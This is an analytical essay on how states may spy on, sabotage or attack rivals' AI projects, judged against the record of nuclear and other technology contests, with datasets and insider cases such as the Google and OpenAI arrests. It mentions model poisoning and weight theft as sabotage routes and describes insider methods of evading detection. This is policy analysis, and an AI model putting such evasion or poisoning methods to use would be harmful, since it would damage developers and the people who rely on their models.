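# Hacking, sabotage and espionage between states over AI, judged by the record of earlier technologies

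## What the question asks and what an AI project consists of

Rival states have long spied on, copied, sabotaged and occasionally bombed one another's technology programmes. Soviet agents stole designs from the American atomic bomb project in the 1940s. More than sixty years later Stuxnet, malicious software that most analysts trace to the United States and Israel, wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant. States have also targeted one another's work on aircraft and semiconductors. They have begun to target artificial intelligence (AI) too, because they see frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, as a source of military and economic strength.

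The first question is which forms of hacking, sabotage and espionage states, including the United States and its allies, are likely to use against each other over AI. The evidence from AI covers only a few years, and much of it is accusation. The record of older technologies is far longer, but it concerns reactors, bombers and transistors, and an AI model is a different sort of object. The second question is therefore how far anyone can trust that record as a guide.

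### Four forms of contest

Espionage means secretly obtaining information that its holder protects, whether through a spy, a bribed employee or a hacked server. A state can also steal or smuggle goods, which for AI mostly means getting chips and chipmaking equipment past export controls, the laws that restrict the sale of listed technology to certain countries or buyers. Sabotage means deliberately damaging, slowing or corrupting a rival's work or equipment, and it is covert when the sponsor hides its role. Physical attack means violence against buildings, machines or people. These categories overlap. An agent who blows up a power transformer commits both sabotage and a physical attack, and a hacker who can copy a file for espionage can often alter it for sabotage too.

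Stealing information or goods helps a state catch up, while sabotage and attack set its rival back without advancing the state itself.

States can use espionage to find out how far a rival has got, as well as to copy its work. Public information gives only a rough answer. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, which tracks AI hardware, estimated Google DeepMind's computing capacity at the end of 2025 as equivalent to between about 1.0 and 2.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, a wide range even though Google is a listed company that publishes accounts. A government that wants to slow a rival needs more precise information. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a world where states hold back each other's AI by threatening sabotage, which it says can be stable only if they have "sufficient visibility" into each other's work. The sabotage it describes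 escalates from cyberattacks and the poisoning of models to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed using this kind of threat as a deterrent, under the name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

Trying to catch up with a rival can conflict with trying to hold it back, because a state that relies on a rival's research has some reason to let that research continue. The political scientist Karl Mueller, in his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), suggests that China might choose to be a "fast follower" that lets American firms go first, collects their results by espionage, and regards attacking them as counterproductive. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes a related dilemma for Washington. If rivals can spy on an American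 project to build superintelligent AI, they may keep pace with it; if they can't, the project may provoke military intervention. Both arguments are based on incentives rather than observed cases, but they give one reason not to treat the four forms as stages that every contest must go through in order.

### The parts of an AI project and their owners

An AI project turns chips, electricity, data and expertise into a file. The file holds the model weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with a copy and suitable chips can run the model. RAND, the American research institute, called the weights a developer's "crown jewels" in 2024 because they are the product of all the spending on data, algorithms and computing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts that spending at hundreds of millions of dollars for a closed model, one whose weights the developer keeps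 to itself. A rival can also acquire some of a model's abilities without the file through distillation, which means training another model on its answers.

The training methods are the code, settings and sequence of steps that a developer uses to produce the weights. The developer applies them in a training run, a computation that often lasts months on thousands of chips. Some of the method is recorded in documents and code, but the rest is tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and documents do not convey. A rival needs the staff to obtain that knowledge. An employee can leave for a competitor, or can become an insider in the security sense, someone with legitimate access who passes on secrets or causes damage. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes foreign states recruiting insiders at American AI firms and getting their own people hired into remote jobs under false pretences.

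The physical half of a project is compute, the chips and computing time available for training and running models, together with everything needed to produce and power them. One company, Nvidia, supplies most AI chips, and it manufactures none of them. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) lists the firms behind an Nvidia chip from the company's own annual report:

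- TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea fabricate the processors.
- SK hynix, Samsung and Micron supply high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside the processor.
- Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet work as contractors.

At several points the chain depends mostly or entirely on one firm or one place. The industrial-policy study *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts TSMC's share of advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory, at roughly 90 percent. It puts Taiwan's share of leading-edge processor fabrication at 92 percent, though that figure comes from a 2021 source. ASML of the Netherlands is the world's only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light.

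Each part offers a thief and a saboteur something different:

| Part | Usual owner | What theft gives | What damage does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The developer | A working model, for anyone with chips to run it | Little if the developer has backups; hidden corruption could do more |
| Training methods | The developer | A shorter route to a model of one's own | Subtle errors waste months of computing |
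| Data | The developer and its suppliers | Material for training | Poisoned data can spoil a model's behaviour |
| Staff | Nobody; firms only employ them | Tacit knowledge and access | Threats or killings remove expertise and frighten colleagues |
| Chips | Mostly cloud companies | Compute | Capacity is gone until replacements arrive |
| Chipmaking machines | Chip manufacturers, who buy them from firms such as ASML | The means to make chips, after long work | A shortage that reaches many developers at once |
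| Data centres | Cloud companies and some developers | Nothing portable except what the machines store | Training stops or moves elsewhere |
| Power supply | Utilities, grid companies, some data-centre operators | Nothing | The data centre goes dark |

Nearly everything in the second column is private. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that companies held less than 40 percent of the computing power in its dataset in 2019 and about 80 percent in 2025, while the share held by governments and universities fell from about 60 percent to about 15 percent. Epoch AI calculates that, at the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the AI compute it could track. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies.

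A spy who wants OpenAI's weights can target the company that owns the data centre as well as OpenAI itself, and a saboteur who halts one developer's training run may damage a building that another company owns. The governments that worry most about such operations do not run security at these sites. Mueller points out that private firms can resist protective measures that slow their work if they are not convinced the measures are needed. He describes the Chinese AI sector as more centrally controlled, which would make the problem less acute in China, though he does not say by how much.

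### Secrecy and the law

Spies hide their thefts because a victim who notices will tighten security. The damage from sabotage tends to be noticed, so the sponsor of a covert operation usually tries to hide its own role, or at least to keep it deniable. Retaliation depends on attribution, which means establishing who carried out an operation and on whose orders. Mueller argues that threats of punishment do little against an attacker who expects to stay unidentified, but that attacks small or subtle enough to deny may also achieve less.

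The other motive is to control escalation. Carson (2018), in *Secret Wars*, argued that great powers hide their interventions in other countries' wars to keep those wars limited, partly by giving hawks at home fewer grounds to demand escalation. His most striking evidence is that the victim often helps keep the secret. Between 40,000 and 70,000 Soviet personnel took part in the air war over Korea, as John Schuessler recounts in Goddard's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (2020). American intelligence soon detected them, and Washington kept the secret. Schuessler credits Carson's theory with getting 12 of 16 interventions right. He also finds a tension in it, since a wider war has to be so damaging that every power wants to avoid it, yet likely enough that they all try to prevent it.

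How much of this applies to AI is uncertain. In *Austin Carson* (2019), an E-International Relations interview, Carson confines the theory to limited wars in which larger powers might clash, and says that other considerations often drive secrecy in peacetime covert action. Sabotage of an AI laboratory would most likely be a peacetime act. Carson also says that, as a side effect, an intervener confident that nobody will expose it may be more willing to intervene. That could matter for AI sabotage too.

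International law treats espionage and destruction very differently. No treaty or firm customary rule deals explicitly with peacetime espionage, according to the law article *The Riddle of the Sands*. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, an influential but non-binding study by legal experts, holds that peacetime cyber espionage does not in itself violate international law, although the method might. CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited centre in Estonia, reports this and the American government's similar view in its reference page *Peacetime cyber espionage*. Spies go to prison because domestic law usually forbids the same acts. In 2015 the United States and China promised each other not to steal trade secrets by hacking for commercial advantage, and the G20 countries endorsed the same principle, but the prevailing opinion is that these pledges have not created binding customary law. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter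 prohibits the use of force, and CCDCOE's *Use of force* describes an emerging consensus that this covers cyber operations that cause physical damage, injury or death. The standard American examples, repeated in the Congressional Research Service's *Use of Force in Cyberspace* (2023), are operations that cause a nuclear meltdown, open a dam or crash aircraft. States disagree about operations that cause no physical damage; France, the Netherlands and Norway allow that some could count as force. A missile strike on a data centre would therefore clearly fall under the ban, but it is disputed whether the ban covers secretly spoiling a training run, which would waste months and a great deal of money.

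### Arguing from precedent

Arguing from precedent means identifying what caused states' behaviour in earlier contests, or the results of that behaviour, and then checking whether the same cause is present in the new case. Suppose an air raid once set back a nuclear programme because everything depended on a single reactor. The raid is a precedent for AI only if an AI project also depends on some single thing that a rival can hit and the owner cannot soon replace. A count of past cases without their causes shows that states are willing to do something, but not whether doing it to an AI project would work.

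The count is unreliable. Dan Reiter notes in Goddard's roundtable that states which want an operation secret at the time often want it secret afterwards, and conceal or destroy the records. Evidence may be thinner for recent operations, small ones and those of authoritarian governments. Failed or exposed operations also leave traces that successful ones may not, so known cases could give a wrong picture of both how often states act and how well their operations go.

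The nuclear bomb supplies the largest share of the precedents, and Hendrycks and colleagues build their strategy on the comparison. AI may differ from the bomb in at least six ways that could break the link between cause and result:

1. Private ownership. Governments commissioned and controlled the early bomb programmes. Companies own most of what a frontier AI project consists of.
2. Open publication. Bomb designers worked behind classification. AI researchers publish many of their methods, and some developers release the weights of their models for anyone to download.
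3. Copying at no cost. Stolen bomb plans still left the thief to build the plants and make the explosive material. Weights are software, and a copy performs exactly as the original does. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) observes that a thief can compress a single copy and carry it off.
4. Dependence on compute. Neither training nor running a large model is possible without many advanced chips. Hendrycks and colleagues give chips the place that uranium had in the nuclear age.
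5. Fast obsolescence. A bomb design from the 1950s would still destroy a city, whereas a frontier model soon falls behind its successors. Chips typically last only a few years, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), though a country that can manufacture them keeps that ability for much longer.
6. No test that outsiders can detect. A nuclear explosion shakes seismometers on other continents. A training run gives no comparable signal, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that secret data centres, or training spread over many sites, would hamper outside inspection.

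## How often states have spied on, sabotaged or attacked rivals' technology

A base rate, or how often something has happened in the past, is a sensible first guess at how often it will happen again. Four datasets supply base rates for contests between states over technology. Two cover cyber operations, one covers Chinese espionage in the United States, and one covers attacks on nuclear programmes. They cover different years and count different things, so comparing their totals means little without checking the definitions.

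### Cyber operations

The political scientists Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness count cyber operations partly to correct what they regard as exaggeration. In *How We Stopped Worrying about Cyber Doom and Started Collecting Data* (2018), they complained that hyperbolic claims based on limited observations had drowned out measured ones. Their Dyadic Cyber Incident and Campaign Dataset (DCID) covers pairs of states that are active rivals. Each case is an identified operation by one state against the other, and it may include many separate attacks. The dataset leaves out criminals and other non-state groups. *Expanding the Dyadic Cyber Incident and Campaign Dataset (DCID)* (Maness, Valeriano and colleagues, 2023) presented version 2.0, which covers 2000 to 2020.

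That version contains 433 incidents, up from 266 in version 1.5. In the Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace*, the team classed 61 percent as espionage, 28 percent as simple disruptions, such as knocking a website offline, and 10.7 percent as more serious "degradation" attacks, which damage a rival's networks or equipment. That works out at roughly 264, 121 and 46 incidents. Degradation is the category closest to sabotage of a technology programme, and espionage outnumbers it by nearly six to one.

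Most of the operations were also mild. The team rated severity on a scale from one (probing a network) to ten (mass death). On that scale, 115 incidents reached level four, a few reached five or six, and none went higher. The victim made a concession in only 2.8 percent of cases, or about twelve. Espionage is not usually meant to force concessions, so it is fairer to count only the roughly 170 disruptive and degrading incidents. Even if all twelve concessions came from those, the rate would be about 7 percent.

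The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, uses a broader definition. Its *Cyber Operations Tracker* includes any publicly known operation since 2005 whose perpetrator has suspected ties to a state, whether or not the two countries are rivals. When CFR launched the tracker in late 2017, it listed nearly 200 incidents and sixteen suspected sponsor countries, including newcomers such as Vietnam, Kazakhstan and Mexico. The incidents ranged from espionage and defaced websites to data destruction and sabotage. The list has grown quickly since then. Hoaxlines' *CFR Cyber Operations Tracker lists 147 operations for 2022* reports almost as many operations for that year alone as the original list had for twelve years. The Russian invasion explains some of the increase, since several of the 2022 entries concern Ukrainian targets, and better reporting may explain some of the rest.

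The number of recorded incidents depends heavily on definitions. The newer *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents*, from the European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC), contains 3,416 incidents that began between 2000 and 2024, about eight times the DCID total. It includes attacks on political targets whoever carried them out, and since 2023 it has also included any attack on critical infrastructure, so its larger total does not show that states are eight times as aggressive as Valeriano and Maness thought.

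### Chinese espionage in the United States

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, keeps a list of espionage cases linked to China and directed at the United States. An earlier edition, *Survey of Chinese-linked Espionage in the United States Since 2000* (2022), had 152 cases. The current edition has 224, the latest of which is the balloon that American forces shot down in February 2023. The list leaves out espionage against other countries and against American firms inside China. It also excludes more than 1,200 lawsuits in which American companies accused Chinese entities of stealing intellectual property, as well as smuggling, of which the earlier edition counted 50 cases separately.

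Where CSIS could identify the actor and the purpose, the target was commercial technology in 54 percent of incidents, military technology in 29 percent, and information on civilian agencies or politicians in 17 percent. Hacking accounted for 46 percent, and the rest usually involved a person with access. The list includes almost no sabotage, as one would expect from a survey of espionage, but espionage and sabotage can be hard to separate. In one entry, hackers took information from 23 American gas pipeline companies that they could have used for sabotage later.

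As a count of state operations, the figure of 224 is too high in one respect. Only 49 percent of incidents directly involved Chinese soldiers or officials, while 41 percent involved private Chinese citizens, and many of those entries describe an employee who took files to a competing firm. Some of these people may have had official backing, but theft for a new employer is not necessarily a state operation. CSIS also lists some events twice. The gas pipeline intrusions appear under both June 2012 and February 2013, and Peter Kisang Kim, an engineer who stole trade secrets from the chip company Broadcom, has one entry for his indictment and another for his sentence.

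The trend over time is hard to interpret for the same reason. CSIS found that 69 percent of the incidents came to light after Xi Jinping took power in late 2012, which implies nearly three times the earlier rate. It warns that the increase since 2009 could reflect more spying, or more attention and an American government less reluctant to name China. It also reports that incidents fell sharply after Obama and Xi's 2015 agreement on commercial hacking, but the drop reversed within a year. Beijing may have briefly kept its promise, or its hackers may have been harder to catch for a while.

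None of this shows which states spy on which for economic gain. The CSIS list covers only China, so it cannot support CSIS's claim that Chinese incidents far outnumber those of any other country. The DCID covers several countries, and its compilers mention that William Akoto has used it to study how international trade relates to cyber operations. But it includes only active rivals, which limits its use for that question, because companies in friendly countries also have secrets worth stealing. A proper answer would need a count that includes allies and separates commercial theft from military espionage.

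### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Physical attacks on a rival's technology are much rarer. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected every known case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state struck, or seriously considered striking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. They counted a strike as seriously considered only if a leader or cabinet-level official authorised force, asked another country to join in, or argued for a strike in private deliberations.

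Fuhrmann later updated the survey in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* and counted strikes on "more than a dozen occasions" since 1941. Most occurred in a few conflicts. The Allies repeatedly attacked a heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway. Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors during their war in the 1980s, and the United States struck Iraqi nuclear sites in 1991, 1993 and 1998. Israel destroyed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007.

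States also planned or considered many attacks that they did not carry out. The Kennedy administration considered attacking China's nuclear programme with anything from Taiwanese saboteurs to tactical nuclear weapons. Egypt had plans to destroy Israel's Dimona reactor in 1967. In the 1970s the Soviet Union asked the United States to help it attack a South African plant, but Washington did not take up the idea. Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta and called it off at the last minute. The United States seriously considered bombing North Korean facilities in 1994.

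| Dataset | What counts as a case | Years | Total | Spying and disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCID 2.0 (Maness, Valeriano and colleagues) | A cyber operation by one state against an active rival | 2000–2020 | 433 | 61% espionage, 28% disruption, 10.7% degradation |
| Cyber Operations Tracker (CFR) | A publicly known cyber operation with a suspected state sponsor | From 2005 | Nearly 200 at launch in 2017; 147 for 2022 alone | Includes both |
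| Chinese espionage survey (CSIS) | A public report of Chinese espionage or covert influence in the United States | 2000 to February 2023 | 224 | Almost all espionage |
| Nuclear attacks (Fuhrmann and Kreps) | A strike on nuclear facilities, or serious consideration of one | 1941–2000; Fuhrmann's survey continues to 2007 | More than a dozen strikes in the longer survey, plus the cases considered | Attacks only |

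Fuhrmann and Kreps compared the nuclear programmes that states attacked or considered attacking with the many they left alone. States were more likely to attack or consider it when the two countries had already fought each other, when the country building the bomb was highly autocratic, and when their foreign-policy interests diverged. They argue that each of these conditions makes a rival's bomb look more threatening. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria, both of which it had already fought, but left Algeria's nuclear plants alone although Algeria was also hostile.

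Fox and colleagues re-ran the analysis in 2020 and obtained the same estimate for past violence, a coefficient of 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006, according to FORRT's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications. An effect nearly three standard errors from zero is unlikely to be due to chance. Because the check used the original data and code, it confirmed the arithmetic but didn't test whether the cases were well chosen.

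More surprisingly, Fuhrmann and Kreps found that the prospect of military retaliation did not deter states from attacking, and that fear of international condemnation did not seem to influence them either. In individual cases, however, Fuhrmann reports that Washington held off from attacking China and North Korea partly because officials thought the military costs too high, and that Indian officials feared the world would condemn a raid on Kahuta. George W. Bush wrote in his memoirs that he refused to bomb the Syrian reactor because doing so would cause "severe blowback". Fuhrmann acknowledges in a note that many such considerations were insignificant in the statistical analysis. Leaders may exaggerate their prudence afterwards. The dataset may also contain too few attacks to detect a deterrent effect that was real in particular cases.

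Most of the attacks took place during wars, and some had little to do with nuclear weapons. Iraq's raids on the Iranian power plant at Bushehr, for example, were part of a wider campaign against economic targets. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) counted only two peacetime strikes since 1941, the Israeli raids on Iraq and Syria, so they evidently treated the American strikes of 1993 and 1998 as part of a continuing conflict. They also thought an attack on Iran was less likely than the press implied, because neither Israel nor the United States had a history of open war with it. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Israel and Iran had exchanged direct fire in 2024, so the attack is compatible with their reasoning even though it counts against the 2012 forecast.

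The statistical results are of little use in predicting whether the United States or China would bomb the other's data centres, because the 2010 study covers only targets without nuclear weapons and both countries now have them. Attacks on nuclear-armed states are rarer still. The Soviet Union seriously considered striking Chinese nuclear facilities in 1969 but did not, and Iraq fired Scud missiles at Dimona in 1991 but missed. An American attack on a Chinese AI project would otherwise meet all three conditions, since the two countries fought each other in Korea, their interests diverge, and China is autocratic. A Chinese attack on an American project would target a democracy, and Fuhrmann notes that every strike on a country without nuclear weapons was against a non-democracy.

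### Undiscovered operations

An operation enters these datasets only after someone has discovered it, linked it to a government and made it public. EuRepoC warns that non-detection and non-disclosure may hide a great number of cases, and CSIS calls its own list "more anecdotal than we would like". Discovery can take decades. When American prosecutors charged the former Boeing engineer Dongfan Chung in 2008, they concluded that he had been working on Chinese orders since at least 1979. Hackers got into the Starwood hotel chain's systems in 2014, but the breach became public only in 2018. Any count of operations against AI companies over the past few years is bound to rise as more of them are discovered.

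Western governments and security firms publish most of the reports, which skews the record towards operations against Western targets. The DCID team had help from US Army Cyber Command and other American state bodies, and says it can moderate the resulting bias but not remove it. It searched the same public sources for American operations as for everyone else's, but those sources are more likely to reveal a Chinese operation than an American one. According to the CSIS list, hackers linked to Chinese intelligence were using hacking tools from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service, more than a year before those tools leaked to the public. One possible explanation is that they had caught the NSA using the tools on Chinese networks and kept quiet about it. In that case, the Chinese government knew of an American operation that no public dataset could have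 counted at the time.

This problem affects the count of physical attacks least. It is hard to bomb a reactor without anyone noticing, so the count is probably close to complete, although closed archives may still hold plans that leaders considered and dropped. The CSIS list averages about ten cases a year for one pair of countries, while Fuhrmann's survey finds roughly one strike on a nuclear programme every five years worldwide. The gap remains large after removing double entries and private thieves, and undiscovered thefts could only widen it.

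It is harder to estimate how common covert sabotage is, because thefts and sabotages may be discovered at different rates. In an invented example, the public record contains 80 thefts and 10 sabotages, a ratio of eight to one. If investigators discover one theft in five but one sabotage in two, because broken machines attract attention, there were really 400 thefts and 20 sabotages. The true ratio is then twenty to one, so the public record makes sabotage look more common relative to theft than it is.

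Now suppose that sabotage is better hidden. The number of thefts stays at 400, and only the discovery rate for sabotage changes:

| Share of sabotages discovered | True number of sabotages | Thefts for each sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 in 5 | 50 | 8 |
| 1 in 10 | 100 | 4 |
| 1 in 40 | 400 | 1 |
| 1 in 80 | 800 | 0.5 |

The true ratio of thefts to sabotages equals the known ratio multiplied by the discovery rate for sabotage and divided by the discovery rate for theft. With eight known thefts for each known sabotage, the two are equally common if investigators are eight times as likely to discover a theft. In the DCID, espionage outnumbers degradation by 5.7 to one, so the two would be equally common if investigators were 5.7 times as likely to discover espionage.

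Nobody knows the discovery rates, and they probably differ between kinds of sabotage. A website that goes offline is obvious at once, so the DCID probably records a larger share of all simple disruptions than of all espionage. Sabotage that looks like an ordinary malfunction is harder to detect, and the sabotage program fast16 went unnoticed for some twenty years. Large training runs also fail without sabotage, so a developer whose model turns out worse than expected may blame its own engineers before it suspects a foreign government.

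## Spies and insiders

Many of the thieves on the CSIS list worked for the victim or had an accomplice who did, so they did not need to hack anything. Some of the most valuable thefts on record happened this way, including the theft of the first plutonium bomb's design.

### How an insider operation runs

Every such operation needs someone with access. An intelligence service can try to get its own person hired, but it is usually quicker to find an existing employee who has a reason to help. Common motives are political belief, money, resentment, and loyalty to a country or a relative. Services also use threats. An officer or a go-between may cultivate the employee for months before asking for anything. Some spies volunteer by offering secrets to a foreign official.

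The insider then has to remove the material and deliver it. An employee today can copy thousands of pages in minutes, though the employer's computers may log the transfer. To deliver the material, the spy may meet a courier or use a dead drop, a hiding place where one person leaves a package for another so that the two never meet. When the Justice Department charged two Chinese nationals with trying to recruit American service members for Beijing, the FBI's director said the scheme had used dead drops to pay its sources. An employee who plans to start a company with the stolen material needs no courier or handler, so he is harder to connect to any state. An employer who is watching may notice the theft within days. Otherwise it may stay hidden until a defector or a decrypted message reveals it.

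The United States has run such operations too. Adolf Tolkachev, an engineer at a Moscow radar institute, began approaching American officials in 1977 because he hated the Soviet system. The CIA ignored him for more than a year because it suspected a trap. He then photographed secret documents at home during his lunch breaks and handed over the film at meetings in Moscow. American officials estimated that his material on Soviet radars and aircraft had saved them about two billion dollars in research. The KGB caught him in 1985, after a dismissed CIA trainee betrayed him, and the Soviet authorities executed him the following year. The United States gained a great deal from his material even though it was ahead in much of this technology, so espionage can help leading countries as well as those that are behind.

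### The atomic spies

Klaus Fuchs was a German physicist and communist who fled to Britain after the Nazis took power. When he joined British nuclear weapons research in 1941, he told a contact in the German Communist Party that he had information for Moscow. Britain sent him to the United States at the end of 1943 to work on the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb. He gave the Soviets methods for separating uranium-235, the isotope that can fuel a bomb, from ordinary uranium. After moving to the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, he also gave them the design of the implosion bomb, in which conventional explosives squeeze a plutonium core until it can sustain an explosive chain reaction.

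Theodore Hall, the youngest physicist on the project, independently gave the Soviets the same design. He graduated from Harvard at 18, and at 19 he approached a Soviet representative in New York and volunteered. According to notes that the former KGB officer Alexander Vassiliev took in the agency's archives, Hall thought only the Soviet Union could be trusted with such a weapon. Since nobody could take it away from the other countries, he wanted Moscow to follow the work closely enough to escape blackmail after the war. In the 1990s he defended himself on similar grounds, suggesting that an American monopoly might have led to the bombing of China.

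David Greenglass was an army machinist at Los Alamos who made parts for the implosion experiments. His brother-in-law Julius Rosenberg, already a Soviet agent, recruited him through Greenglass's wife. Greenglass understood much less than the two physicists, but he could supply sketches of the moulds for the explosive charges and a piece of the triggering mechanism. He shared Rosenberg's politics and also accepted money. Fuchs took money too, and said he did so to prove his loyalty, having heard that the KGB used payment to bind its agents.

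Among the other spies, Alan Nunn May supplied a tiny sample of uranium-235 and information on a Canadian reactor, and Russell McNutt supplied plans of the uranium plant at Oak Ridge. The historians John Earl Haynes and Harvey Klehr, writing with Vassiliev, put the total at about 10,000 pages of technical material. Fewer than one in a thousand of the project's employees were Soviet spies.

Counterintelligence missed the atomic spies partly because the Soviet Union was an ally and security officers worried more about Germany. The FBI and army intelligence shared responsibility for catching spies and disliked each other. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, was anxious to hide its enormous budget from Congress, and he later testified that his security staff had concentrated on leaks and indiscretions rather than disloyalty. MI5, the British security service, discounted a report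 from a Nazi consulate that Klaus Fuchs was a communist, and the Americans accepted the British clearance.

The more basic difficulty was that the project needed the best physicists available, and many of them had left-wing sympathies or had recently fled Europe. Groves overrode his security officers to keep Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos and had many communist friends. A rule strict enough to exclude Fuchs would probably have excluded Oppenheimer too.

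American codebreakers exposed the network by decrypting wartime KGB cables in the Venona project. They matched one source's cover names to Fuchs's career, and he confessed to MI5 in early 1950. His confession led investigators to his courier, Harry Gold. The Soviets had broken their own rules in 1945 by sending Gold to collect from both Fuchs and Greenglass on one trip, so Gold's arrest led to Greenglass. Rosenberg and his wife were convicted on Greenglass's testimony and died in the electric chair. Hall admitted nothing under questioning, and the government let him go because it was unwilling to reveal in court that it could read Soviet cables. His role became public only in 1995.

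### How much time the Soviet Union saved

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, a copy of the American plutonium design, in August 1949. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) cites estimates that it could have built one by 1951 or 1952 without espionage, which would mean that spying saved two to three years. In 1951 a committee of the US Congress had estimated the saving at 18 months or more. Holloway's figure seems to be an informed judgement rather than a calculation, but it fits the fact that Soviet scientists tested their own lighter and more powerful design in 1951.

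Michael Gordin is more doubtful. In *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), he describes how laboriously Soviet scientists checked and adapted the stolen material, partly because they feared American disinformation, and he leaves open whether it saved them any time. He does accept that the material greatly reduced their uncertainty. The scientists' leaders had reason to expect execution if the first test failed, and getting the same design from two spies who did not know about each other was reassuring.

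Holloway's range is more plausible, because checking a design normally takes less work than inventing and then checking one. The implosion design also helped the Soviets work around a shortage of high-grade uranium ore, most of which the Western allies had bought up. Separating enough uranium-235 from the remaining ore would have been slow and expensive. The Soviets could more easily breed plutonium from poor ore, but a plutonium bomb requires implosion. Even so, the estimate applies to a country that already had excellent physicists and was willing to spend whatever the project required, since documents alone are not enough to reproduce a technology.

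Those two or three years mattered. Haynes, Klehr and Vassiliev argue that Stalin supported North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950 partly because he expected the Soviet bomb to deter the United States from intervening. The United States intervened anyway, but without the bomb Stalin might have made Kim Il Sung wait.

### Linwei Ding and the problem of proving a state's hand

The best documented insider theft from an AI company took place at Google. Linwei Ding joined the company as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on software for the data centres where it trains its models. In the original indictment, summarised in ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*, prosecutors alleged that he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account over about a year. To avoid detection, they said, he copied the files' contents into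 a note-taking application, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those. According to the Justice Department, he was also secretly affiliating himself with AI companies in China during this time, including one he had founded. He used no courier, and no one has proved that a spy service was involved.

Google noticed some of the uploads only in December 2023, after the main copying had ended. Ding told an investigator that he had wanted a record of his work and did not plan to leave. Prosecutors said he had a colleague scan his badge at the office three times so he would appear to be there, booked a one-way ticket to Beijing and resigned. Google then learned that he had pitched his company to investors in China, and called in the FBI.

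In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The two crimes differ mainly in whom the thief means to benefit. For theft of trade secrets, he need only intend to enrich himself or someone else at the owner's expense. For economic espionage, prosecutors must prove that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or something it controls. In August the judge set aside the economic-espionage counts because the evidence did not prove an intent to benefit the Chinese government. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to a day under 12 months. US sanctions and an appeal followed.

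Ding's sales pitch offered to copy and upgrade Google's platform and then build one "suited to China's national conditions", according to ABC News. A prosecutor can read that as a promise to serve the state, but an ordinary Chinese founder might also use it to appeal to investors in an industry that the government subsidises. Beijing could benefit from such a theft without having asked for it, in which case investigators would find no instructions. In the earlier case of the Boeing engineer Dongfan Chung, investigators did find letters in which Chinese officials told him what to collect. He was sentenced to more than 15 years in prison.

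On the public evidence, the Ding case should count as a private theft that might have helped China, not as a Chinese state operation. Officials may still have been involved, even though this was not proved in court. The US government knew that Hall was a Soviet spy but could not prove it without revealing its codebreaking. A government today may hold similar evidence about a thief at an AI company, or it may overstate its case, and outsiders cannot reliably tell which.

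### The recording device at OpenAI

The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer at OpenAI, on 9 October 2026. *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, an Associated Press report in Mint, describes the criminal complaint. On 30 September, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a conference room television. Footage showed Alfozan near the room, which he was not authorized to use, about six times in September. The company then put a camera in the room, and it filmed him checking behind the television. He had also used an internal tool to look up meeting rooms and calendars. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

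The complaint accuses Alfozan only of intercepting conversations. It gives no purpose for the recordings and alleges no link to a state. Senior officials hinted at more from the start, and prosecutors soon described possible links to keep him in jail. In October they told the court that a member of the Saudi royal family had repeatedly tried to recruit him for an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia, as The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* reports. They said he might have wanted to enrich himself, help a foreign government, or both. UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody* adds that he had allegedly searched for information about OpenAI's meetings with a Saudi ministry and with Humain, the state's AI company. The Saudi consulate offered to cover his bail.

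The indictment of 27 October contained the same single charge, according to Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings*. Alfozan pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors had stressed that a Saudi military official booked flights out of the country for Alfozan's wife and baby. Alfozan's lawyer replied that the official was the wife's brother-in-law, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026).

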